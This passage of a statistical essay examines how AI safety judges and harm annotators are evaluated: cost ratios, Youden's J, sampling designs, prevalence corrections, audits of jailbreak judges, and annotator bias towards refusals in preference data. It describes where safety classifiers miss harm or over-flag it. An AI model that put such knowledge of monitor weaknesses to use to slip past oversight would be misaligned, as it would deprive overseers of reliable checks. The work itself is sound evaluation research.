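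F1 also leaves out the benign items that the annotator passes correctly, so it doesn't show that both judges make more errors than a constant label would. Both judges score far higher on F1 than either constant label.

**Net benefit**, which some medical researchers use, is the only one of these metrics that requires an explicit choice of λ, the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. It equals the number of correct flags minus 1/λ times the number of false alarms, all divided by the number of items. With a λ of 10, judge A's 63 correct flags and 133 false alarms per 1,000 responses are worth as much as catching 49.7 violations with no false alarms. Judge B's are worth 40.1. Never flagging always scores zero, and flagging everything scores −8.7 per 1,000 responses.

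Net benefit and expected cost rank annotators in the same order if they use the same λ. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always means that an annotator does only as well as the better of two constant labels, flagging everything or flagging nothing, whereas a net benefit of 0 means only that it does as well as flagging nothing. Net benefit may still be easier to explain to people who think in terms of harms caught.

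Several papers argue for making the costs of errors explicit. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) objects to balanced accuracy because it mixes values with class frequencies, and argues that any metric that does this will rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly. Accuracy passes the paper's test because its weights are fixed, but it ranks classifiers correctly only for people who would weight errors the same way. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) note that there is still no agreed metric, and propose a weighted accuracy designed to minimise the total cost of errors.

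### The case for Youden's J

Collot and colleagues have a reason for choosing J that doesn't depend on the cost of individual errors. Their judges don't filter anything. They label responses from several models so that developers can tell which model breaks the rules more often. If a share x of a model's responses are violations, the judge will report a share of

recall on harmful items × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x).

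When x rises by some amount, the reported share rises by J times that amount. If one model has a violation rate of 10% and another 5%, judge A (with a J of 0.61) will report a difference of 3.1 points and judge B (0.49) a difference of 2.5. A judge with a higher J therefore shrinks real differences less. Smits's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the shrinkage is the same whatever anyone thinks of missed harm. (A known J can also be used to undo the shrinkage on average.)

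The paper tests the idea in a simulation with 100,000 rounds. Each round has three imaginary judges with randomly chosen error rates and five models whose true violation rates lie between 1% and 50%. The best judge is the one that puts the most pairs of models in the right order. The simulation then applies each metric to pick a judge, using a separate set of labelled examples.

| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
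|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy did best. In the table, choosing by accuracy gives about twice the loss of choosing by balanced accuracy, and choosing by F1 gives nearly three times the loss. Collot and colleagues understate this gap in the main text, where they write that choosing by accuracy or F1 gives roughly 30–50% more ranking error.

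The sample sizes behind these figures are unclear. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same table. Random variation in a measured rate is about three times as large with 200 responses as with 2,000.

The simulated judges are also much worse than real candidates would be. The simulation draws each judge's recall on harmful items and its false-alarm rate independently, each anywhere from 0 to 100%. Half of the judges are therefore worse than guessing, and in one round out of eight all three are, so many of the choices must be easy. Choosing between two decent judges is harder, and the simulation gives little evidence of how well J would do there.

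### Sampling noise

J measures how much of a real difference between two models appears in the judge's labels, but it doesn't account for sampling noise. Developers estimate each model's violation rate from a limited number of responses, and the estimate varies more between samples as the judge flags more responses, up to half of them. If a judge flags a share q of responses, the standard deviation of its label is √(q(1 − q)). Dividing J by this standard deviation shows how clearly a small difference between two models will stand out from the noise.

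These are calculations for the two judges in the example, assuming that their recalls stay the same at other prevalences:

| Prevalence | J / standard deviation, judge A | J / standard deviation, judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 8.3% | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 1% | 1.71 | 1.81 |

At 8.3% prevalence the judges are almost tied despite the large gap in J, because A's extra false alarms add nearly as much noise as the extra harms it catches add signal. Below about 7%, B is better. At 1%, a team using A would need 11% more responses than one using B to detect the same difference with the same confidence.

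The paper's other example is stronger evidence against J. Two judges label 1,000 responses, of which 200 are positive. The first judge finds 50 of the positives and raises 20 false alarms, while the second finds 40 and raises none. The paper calls the first judge better because its balanced accuracy is slightly higher (61% against 60%). But J divided by the standard deviation is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the first would need about a third more responses to tell two models apart.

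On any one test set, this adjusted J ranks annotators in the same order as an older metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient. Ferrer criticises that coefficient for rewarding annotators whose labels are lopsided. How often an annotator says "harmful" is neither good nor bad in itself, Ferrer argues, so two annotators with the same J should get the same score. That seems right for a filter but wrong for comparing models, because lopsided labels vary less between samples.

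None of this makes accuracy or F1 a good choice. J is reasonable when violations are fairly common or there are so many responses that noise hardly matters. When violations are rare and the sample is limited, the adjusted version better suits what Collot and colleagues want to do.

They also acknowledge that the argument assumes a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, although judges sometimes favour their own responses or those of related models. With judge A at 8.3% prevalence, a real gap of 2 points between two models appears as 1.2 points, and a false-alarm rate only 1.3 points higher on the safer model would hide it completely. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' audit of the office assistant, the judge's false-alarm rate differed by 12 points between answers with and without memory.

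Collot and colleagues also say that balanced accuracy doesn't fully describe a judge's errors, and that a safety team may care most about very high recall on violations. They recommend looking at the two error rates as well. When a label has many classes, rare classes with few or unreliable examples can make the average unstable.

### Safety-Flag's cost map

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu used the error rates of the six general-purpose models to work out which would have the lowest expected cost at five levels of prevalence and three cost ratios. The table gives the model Hu identified in each case. The costs per 1,000 items are calculated from the published rates, and brackets mark the cases where giving every item the same label would have a lower expected cost.

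| λ | π = 1% | π = 5% | π = 10% | π = 25% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo 102 (never flag 10) | OLMo 120 (never flag 50) | OLMo 142 (never flag 100) | Qwen-32B 161 | Qwen-32B 137 |
| 5 | OLMo 124 (never flag 50) | Qwen-32B 198 | Qwen-32B 211 | Qwen-32B 248 | Qwen-32B 311 |
| 10 | OLMo 151 (never flag 100) | Qwen-32B 220 | Qwen-32B 254 | Qwen-32B 357 | Gemma 511 (flag everything 500) |

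Hu concludes that OLMo-2-7B is preferable when harm is rare, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. But in all five cases where OLMo wins, never flagging anything costs less. OLMo does well at low prevalence because it comes closest to never flagging. In the one case where Gemma wins, flagging everything costs slightly less, which leaves only the nine wins for Qwen2.5-32B.

At 1% prevalence, never flagging anything is better than using any model on the map until λ reaches about 20. By then Qwen2.5-32B does about as well as OLMo, and it soon does much better, so OLMo is not the best choice at any λ for this prevalence.

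That figure is lower for better annotators. GPT-4.1-mini, which Hu tested but left off the map, is worth using at 1% prevalence once λ passes about 7.5. The figure for Llama Guard 3 is about 7, though Hu tested the guards on one fewer benchmark. If GPT-4.1-mini were on the map, it would be the best choice in six of the fifteen cases, including four where Qwen is currently the best.

One reason to be careful with the whole map is that its false-alarm rates are probably too high for ordinary messages, which look dangerous less often. If OLMo wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary benign messages instead of 9.8%, then at 1% prevalence it would do better than never flagging once λ reached about 2.

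The map also compares the models at their default settings, in which each model gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. This amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is right only when λ is 1. For a λ of 10, a team would want to lower the threshold to 9%, using probabilities calibrated for its own traffic. This would change the models' error rates and might change their ranking. Hu has published each model's confidence on every item, so someone could redraw the map with the best threshold for each case.

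### Where the cost ratio comes from

No calculation can determine λ. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on medical tests, leaves the choice between the two errors to clinicians rather than statisticians. For safety labels, the choice would belong to the people who answer for the consequences, and they may disagree. A company that runs a chatbot loses customers through false alarms, while the victims of a missed harm may never have used the product.

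The right λ also depends on how the label is used. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), a study of moderation with real business data, warns that both missed harms and false alarms do damage, and recommends balancing them separately for each application. If a flag only sends a message to a reviewer, a false alarm takes a minute of the reviewer's time. If the flag bans an account, a false alarm does much more damage, so λ should be lower, even though the missed harm is the same.

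*Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers* argues that costs are present whether or not anyone states them, in answer to the common objection that people will never agree on a number and so should leave costs out. It suggests taking the error rates that someone proposes to accept, calculating the cost ratio they imply, and checking that the ratio isn't absurd. This is easy to do for *Safety-Flag*. A team that runs any of Hu's six models at its default setting on traffic with 1% harm must think that one missed harm is at least as bad as 20 false alarms, if Hu's error rates hold there. A ratio of 20 seems far too low for instructions on making a weapon, but it may be too high for mild insults, in which case the team should perhaps turn the annotator off.

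Some developers set a limit on false alarms instead. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for specialised fields, reports how much harm the model catches when it may wrongly flag at most 1% or 5% of safe items. It calls the miss rate the most critical measure for safety-critical uses. A limit is easier to agree on than a cost ratio, and it protects users from an annotator that flags everything. But choosing between limits still involves a cost ratio. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that raising the limit from 1% to 5% increases the number caught from 70 to 85. The 15 extra catches come with 396 extra false alarms, or about 26 for each extra catch.

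Smits says that an exact ratio isn't necessary and that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid. This isn't enough for judges A and B. If a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, λ is above 1, but each of the four options is best for some values in that range. A rough range is often enough, though. For example, A is the best choice for any λ between 5 and 30.

### Severity within the harmful class

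A single λ treats all missed harms as equally bad. Elkan allows the cost of an error to differ from item to item. For example, a bank loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves. For safety labels, this means giving each type of harm its own λ and adding up the costs of the misses.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 3 of the 83 violations in the example are severe, with a λ of 200, and the other 80 are mild, with a λ of 2. The average λ is about 9, and at that value judge A ranks higher. But if A's 20 misses include all three severe violations and B's 36 include none, A's total cost is 767 and B's is 141. The published counts don't show what kinds of violation either judge missed.

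Each cost ratio also needs its own threshold. With a λ of 200, an annotator should flag anything with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and with a λ of 2 the threshold is 33%. An annotator that gives only one probability of "harm" can't apply both thresholds. It would need to estimate the probability of each type of harm, and few test sets have enough severe items to check whether those estimates are accurate.

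False alarms also differ in severity. If an annotator's false alarms fall mostly on people whose work sounds dangerous, the average false alarm will be more severe than it looks from a random sample of users.

### Reporting a range

When people disagree about λ, a paper can report results for a range of values. The simplest way is to list the values at which the best choice changes, as with 1.5, 4 and 39 for the two judges. Readers can then apply their own λ, and those with different values may still choose the same judge.

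The values of λ at which the best option changes depend on prevalence, but they are easy to convert. Ferrer shows that, with fixed error rates, the normalised cost depends on λ and π only through λπ/(1 − π). If harm becomes rarer, each of these values rises by the same factor as the ratio of benign to harmful items. At 1% prevalence, never flagging would have the lowest cost up to a λ of about 13, B from there to 36, and A from 36 to about 350. A team with a λ of 10 that chose A because it had a lower cost on the test set would therefore do better with no judge at this prevalence.

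Another approach is to treat λ as uncertain and average the cost over its possible values. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* does this in training, using probability distributions over the costs. For labels that are already fixed, the total cost is linear in λ, so the average cost is the cost at the average λ. Someone who thinks 2 and 10 are equally likely should therefore use λ = 6 and choose judge A. Judge A costs 32 more than judge B if λ is 2, but 96 less if it is 10.

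## Estimating the two error rates when harm is rare

To compare annotators by cost, a team has to estimate their miss rates and false-alarm rates from labelled items. When harm is rare, a random sample contains very few harmful items from which to estimate the miss rate. Suppose that 2% of messages are harmful and people label 500 random ones. The sample will contain about 10 harmful messages, though 4 or 17 wouldn't be surprising. If the annotator catches 8 of 10, its recall on harmful items is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 94%, so it might miss half of the harm or very little of it. The same sample has about 490 benign messages, enough to estimate recall on benign items to within three points if it is near 90%.

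An interval of plus or minus 5 points around a recall of 90% takes about 138 harmful items. At 2% prevalence, that means labelling 6,900 random messages, and at 1% it means 13,800. Perfect scores on small samples are also weak evidence. An annotator that catches 10 out of 10 could still have a miss rate of 26%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, a team would need 59 harmful items without a single miss. (These figures are all calculations.)

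Adding harmful examples from an existing benchmark takes much less work, but an annotator's recall can vary a lot with the style and source of the text. Recall measured on those examples may be a poor estimate of recall on the team's own traffic.

### Sampling by the annotator's verdict

Harm is more common among flagged items than passed ones, so researchers often sample the two groups separately. For example, an AI annotator might flag 5,000 of 100,000 messages, and people might then label 500 flagged messages and 500 passed ones.

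| | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Messages per label | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Passed | 500 | 2 | 190 | 380 |

Without weights, the annotator seems to have caught 200 of 202 harmful messages (99%) and wrongly flagged 300 of 798 benign ones (38%). Both figures are badly wrong because flagged messages are ten times as common in the sample as in the full set of messages. Weighting each label by the number of messages it represents gives a recall of 2,000/2,380, or 84%, and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

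The weighted recall is still imprecise because it depends on two missed harms that each stand for 190 messages. Recall would have been 91% with one missed harm in the sample and 78% with three. The 95% interval is roughly 59% to 95%. A plain random sample of 1,000 messages would do slightly better, with an interval of about 64% to 93%, because it would include 950 passed messages instead of 500. Sampling equally by verdict estimates precision and the false-alarm rate much better, but it doesn't help estimate misses.

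An annotator that gives a probability of harm allows a better sampling design. Say 300 of the 380 missed harms are among 2,000 messages that the annotator nearly flagged. Labelling 450 of those, 450 of the other passed messages and 100 flagged ones would roughly halve the variance of the recall estimate compared with a random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar system for online platforms, which combines sampling guided by a machine-learning model with labels from a language model to produce daily estimates with confidence intervals. Every message, including those the annotator confidently passed, needs a known chance of selection above zero, or the weights can't correct for what the sample leaves out.

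Weighting can also reveal false alarms. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that call software tools, one person labelled 83 Portuguese responses sampled according to the judge's label. The judge had correctly labelled 38 of the 40 harmful responses and 36 of the 43 benign ones (84%). But it had called 94.8% of all 16,822 responses harmful. After weighting, *Lumen-bench* estimates that a human would call 82.5% of them harmful, with an interval from 69.4% to 92.9%.

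The judge passed 5.2% of the responses, but by this estimate about 17.5% were benign. It can therefore have passed at most 30% of the benign responses, compared with 84% of those in the sample. Even if the benign share were at the low end of its interval, the limit would be 74%.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also samples by verdict, and reports precision and recall instead of accuracy because accuracy would mostly reflect the sampling. That is a good reason to report precision, but recall has the same problem as accuracy, so it needs weights too.

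### Checking only the flags

Some studies have people check only the items that the annotator flagged. This measures precision but gives no information about misses, because any misses are among the unflagged items, which nobody checks. In the example above, precision would be 40% on the 500 flagged messages however much harm the other 95,000 contained.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used this design for one of the largest human audits of jailbreak judges. It collected responses from four models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using five attack methods. StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned judge, scored every response, and people labelled only the 6,642 it flagged. They used a five-point scale, on which partial compliance or worse counted as harmful.

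Schwinn and colleagues chose this design because most attacks fail. One method makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request, so a random sample would consist mostly of refusals. The design is a sensible way to save money if the aim is to find false alarms. But it assumes that people would agree with nearly all of StrongREJECT's "safe" verdicts, and the study has no labels to test this. A few hundred weighted labels on passed responses would at least have shown whether misses were common.

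The paper contradicts itself on how much of the flagged material was harmful. It gives "harmful (1437, 78%)" and "harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The paper also says that the number of responses falls at each step from level 1 (harmless) to level 5 (fully harmful). Levels 1 and 2 must then hold at least two-fifths of the responses, so 78% can't be harmful. On this reading, StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled set was only 22%. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442 in one place, though its two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

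The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack. It reports overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59% for three of them, where flagging every response would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't help much. On Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge gave the harmful response a higher score than the harmless one in 48% to 64% of pairs, depending on the attack.

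Schwinn and colleagues attribute these results to differences between attacks, models and types of harm. The selection of responses could also explain a large part of them. Every harmless response in the set had already been mislabeled as harmful by one judge, and the selection had removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would label correctly.

A calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If 1,000 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and two judges each label 90% of the harmful responses and 90% of the harmless ones correctly, the first judge flags 900 harmful responses and 900 harmless ones. If the second judge shares 70% of the first one's errors, it wrongly flags 630 of those 900 harmless responses and misses 30 of the 900 harmful ones. Its accuracy is 90% on all the responses but 63% on a balanced sample of those the first judge flagged. If the judges share 90% of their errors,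 accuracy on the balanced sample falls to 54%, about what the paper found.

The paper's results suggest that judges share many errors. Three of the four judges, with overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that the other three all got wrong. StrongREJECT wasn't one of the four, so its overlap with them is unknown, and the size of the selection effect can't be calculated. The paper mentions in an appendix that the filter probably increased the share of non-refusals, but only to explain why harmfulness didn't rise as attacks progressed.

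Human error can't explain much of the drop. When the team reviewed 90 labels, it agreed with 95% of them on whether a response was harmful. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a judge with 90% accuracy would still agree with 86% of them.

The results matter for studies of attacks, which count flagged responses as successes. If StrongREJECT's flags are right only 22% of the time in this setting, the attack success rates based on them are far too high. The accuracies of the other four judges are harder to apply to such studies. A study that relied on Llama Guard would count all of its flags, including some on responses that StrongREJECT did not flag. The 51% to 59% figures therefore don't support a general claim that safety judges are little better than chance.

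### Correcting the flag rate

A team that has estimated both recalls can use them to correct the share of items that the annotator flags, which mixes caught harm with false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, to estimate the prevalence of a disease, π, from an imperfect screening test:

π = (flag rate + recall on benign items − 1) / J,

where J is Youden's J. Suppose an annotator flags 12% of messages and both recalls are 0.9. Then π is (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 2.5%. Nearly 10 of the 12 percentage points are false alarms.

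When harm is this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to recall on benign items. At a recall of 0.89 instead of 0.90, it would fall to 1.3%, and at 0.91 it would rise to 3.7%. Recall on harmful items matters much less, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the estimate only to 2.9%. If the annotator had flagged 9% of messages, the formula would give a negative prevalence. That can happen because of sampling error or because the recalls are wrong for this traffic.

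Reporting the corrected figure alone would hide this uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that allows for error in both the flag rate and the two recalls. If the annotator flags a share f of n items, and its recalls are r on m₁ labelled harmful items and s on m₀ labelled benign ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

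[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / J².

They also adjust the counts slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations, the usual interval around an uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while theirs did about 95% of the time.

Their method gives an interval from 0% to 8.5% for the annotator that flags 12% of 10,000 messages, with recalls estimated from 100 harmful and 100 benign items. Labelling more messages with the annotator would hardly narrow the interval, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 benign items. The variance formula multiplies the term for those items by (1 − π)², which is close to 1 when harm is rare.

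Lee and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the human labels unequally, using a rule based on the flag rate and the annotator's error rates. In this example, the rule assigns about 176 labels to benign items and 24 to harmful ones, which lowers the top of the interval to 7.5%. The rule uses the flag rate in place of prevalence, so it still assigns too few labels to benign items when most flags are false alarms, as they are here.

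A team with a small budget must choose between estimating prevalence well, which takes many benign labels, and estimating the miss rate well, which takes many harmful ones.

### When the annotator doesn't help

The same human labels could measure prevalence directly, without an AI annotator. Lee and colleagues work out when using them to calibrate an annotator gives a more precise estimate. With both recalls at 90% and unlimited annotator labels, calibration is more precise only if prevalence is between about 17% and 83%. At 2.5% prevalence, both recalls would have to be nearly 98%.

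In a test of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, human labels alone gave more precise estimates than calibrating any of the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest to making calibration worthwhile. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so. Neither test involves rare harm, where the correction helps less than it does with the roughly even outcomes common in such comparisons.

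Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the annotator's flag rate on all items and subtracts the amount by which it over-flags in a random sample labelled by humans. If the annotator flags 12% of messages overall, and in a sample of 200 it flags 24 while humans flag 5, it over-flags by 9.5 percentage points and the estimate is 2.5%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human estimate and adjusts it using the annotator's labels, weighted by how informative they are.

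Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Here are the margins that their formulas and the standard one for a proportion give at 2.5% prevalence, with both recalls at 0.9, 200 random human labels and unlimited annotator labels:

| Method | 95% margin around 2.5% |
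|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 points |

These margins are rough, because 200 messages would include only about 5 harmful ones. But they suggest that an annotator with a recall of 0.9 on both classes barely improves an estimate of how common harm is when 200 human labels are already available. It can still be useful as a filter.

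One important advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the labelled set can have a different prevalence of harm from the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in that case. If a team measures the same annotator on a balanced set, the misses and false alarms cancel, so the annotator and the humans both label half of the items harmful. Prediction-powered inference then subtracts nothing for over-flagging and gives an estimate of 12% harm instead of 2.5%. A team that added harmful examples to its test set should use Rogan-Gladen or weight the sample.

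*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a third method for small labelled sets. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range the researchers consider plausible. It can also use separate ranges for different groups of responses, because one pair of rates may hide large differences between easy and hard cases.

### Reusing one calibration for several models

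The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the annotator's recalls are the same on the labelled items and on the items it will judge. A team that measures the recalls once and uses them for every model it tests is assuming that they are also the same across models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing recalls in this way can reverse a comparison between two models.

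Fiedler used exam questions with known answers, so the reference labels were not in doubt. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

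| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, recalls measured on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, recalls measured on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

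The shared correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Its intervals were wider than the uncorrected ones but still lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate recalls removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate of the difference was too large.

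A shared correction divides the gap between the two flag rates by J, so a small J magnifies any part of the gap that comes from the judge. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, J was higher and the difference in J between them was within the margin of error. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge, and the interval excluded zero.

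Most safety annotators have a higher J than these judges, but sharing calibration across models is still risky when harm is rare. Suppose 2% of model A's responses and 3% of model B's are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harm from both, but wrongly flags 8% of A's benign responses and 5% of B's. A team that measured only B's error rates and applied them to both models would estimate 5.5% harm for A and 3.0% for B, and wrongly conclude that B is safer. This happens even though the judge's J on B is 0.85 and its false alarm rates differ by only three percentage points. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a much larger difference in their audit of the office assistant.

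Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval before sharing any calibration. The mathematics result shows that a difference near zero isn't enough. These checks also require much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to save, at least until a team has established that the judge treats a particular group of models alike.

### Multiplying by precision

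Papers on jailbreaks sometimes use a simpler correction and multiply the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. Schwinn and colleagues do this, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends it for every paper that reports such a rate. The product is the share of responses that the judge correctly flagged, so it removes the false alarms but leaves out the harm that the judge missed.

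In Gao's comparison, four judges labelled 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set. The reference label was the majority vote of three people. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that 270 of the responses (45.3%) were harmful. The other figures in the table are calculated from the same results.

| Judge | Precision | Recall on harmful items | Flag rate | Flag rate × precision |
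|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The shortcut works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses very little. For the other three, it lowers estimates that were already too low. Qwen2.5-3B flagged 18 responses, of which 16 were harmful, so its precision is high, but it missed 254 of the 270 harmful responses. Dividing by recall as well brings every row back to 45.3%. This has to happen because the precision and recall come from the same responses, so it isn't evidence that the correction would work on new ones.

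Gao acknowledges that precision can't fix judges whose main problem is missed harm. The study is also limited by having a single author, who ran small open models in compressed 4-bit form with one untuned prompt. Some of the very low recalls may come from the prompt, and they are little evidence about current frontier models. The dataset was built to validate the HarmBench classifier, so it may make that judge look better than it is.

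The classifier's accuracy here was 90%, compared with 45% to 58% on the unmodified requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The two studies used different responses and labelling rules, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of selecting flagged responses. But it does show that the classifier doesn't always perform near chance.

Precision also depends on prevalence, so it doesn't carry over from a test set to traffic with less harm. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 52 of 326 benign responses, or 16%. On traffic with 2% harm, it would flag 17.6% of responses if its two error rates stayed the same. Multiplying that 17.6% by the published precision of 0.835 would give an estimate of 14.7% harm, about seven times the true figure. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give 2%.

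When reporting attack success rates, many papers count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of several responses. Each extra flag makes it more likely that at least one is correct. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, that chance is 22% for one flag and 71% for five. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged responses for each request. The benefit will usually be smaller than this, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may well misclassify similar ones.

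### When the reference labels are wrong

Human labels contain errors too, and when harm is rare, a small error rate can badly distort the estimate of recall. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A careful human rater catches 180 of them and wrongly labels 2% of the benign messages, or 196, as harmful. More than half of the rater's 376 "harmful" labels are then wrong.

If its errors are unrelated to the rater's, an annotator with a true recall of 95% on both classes would flag about 171 of the 180 harmful messages and 10 of the 196 benign messages that the rater labelled harmful. Its measured recall on harmful messages would be 181/376, or 48%, because it correctly passed most of the benign messages that the rater had mislabelled. Its measured recall on benign messages would hardly change, at 94.8%.

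On a balanced set, the same rater and annotator would give measured recalls of 93% on harmful items and 87% on benign ones. The measurement error shifts to benign items because the rater's missed harms make up a larger share of the messages they label benign.

Extra labels help most when harm is rare. If three such raters voted and their errors were independent, the measured recall on harmful items would rise from 48% to 90%. Real raters tend to find the same messages difficult, so the improvement would be smaller. *Lumen-bench* had only one rater and warns that none of its estimates removes that person's bias.

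An annotator looks better than it is when it makes the same errors as the raters whose labels are used to test it. If raters miss one harmful message in ten, and an annotator trained on their labels misses only those, its measured recall is 100% while its true recall is 90%. Such errors are especially likely when recognising the harm requires expert knowledge.

If experts correct the labels by reviewing only the items where the annotator and the human disagree, the annotator's scores can only improve, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement. Errors that both made stay in the data. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common those errors are.

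The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't remove errors in the reference labels either. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and leave disagreement between humans to future work. Their method would therefore estimate the share of messages that the rater would call harmful. For the rater above, that is 3.8%, almost twice the true share of 2%.

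## How one-sided errors enter preference data

When developers train a model on an annotator's labels, the annotator's errors can change how the model behaves. Much of this training uses preference pairs. Each pair has one request and two responses, and the annotator says which response is better. A reward model then learns to give each response a score, r, that predicts those choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

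chance that response 1 wins = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model on those scores. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the choices.

AI feedback replaces human choices with an AI annotator's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the annotator's bias as any difference between its probability of preferring a response and the human probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that such a bias can distort the model's training objective.

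### Recoding pairs by content

The order of the two responses is arbitrary. If developers shuffle it, the first response is better in about half of the pairs, so neither label is rare and an annotator that always answers "first" gets only about 50% accuracy. Accuracy therefore seems adequate for pairs, without the problems it has when harm is rare.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give an example in which the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and the annotator mislabels half of the other 20% but makes no other errors. They show that this has the same effect on training a reward model as random errors in 10% of all pairs, because swapping two responses also swaps their labels.

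That works for a bias towards a position, but not for a bias towards a kind of response. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator that always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model. Shuffling would spread its errors evenly over "first" and "second", but every error would still favour GPT-4. (This annotator is also wrong every time the older model is better, whereas their noise model only allows error rates below 50%.)

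To detect a bias towards refusal, a team has to select the pairs that contain one refusal and one answer, then relabel them as "refusal preferred" or "answer preferred" so that recall on each class is meaningful. As with labels on single responses, it also helps to separate harmful requests from benign ones.

A team may not know in advance which kinds of content to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, find them automatically. They represent the responses as numbers, train a small network on the differences between the two responses in each pair, and use a language model to describe the patterns the network finds. A regression then estimates how each pattern changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. In votes from Chatbot Arena, one pattern was refusing the user's request. Running the same analysis on human and AI labels for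 one set of pairs would show where their preferences differ.

### A thousand pairs

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs. In 900 of them, both responses are ordinary answers, and the annotator agrees with humans on 80% of these. The other 100 pair a refusal with an answer, and humans prefer the refusal in 50 and the answer in the other 50. The table compares two annotators, one that always prefers the refusal in these 100 pairs and one that chooses between the responses at random.

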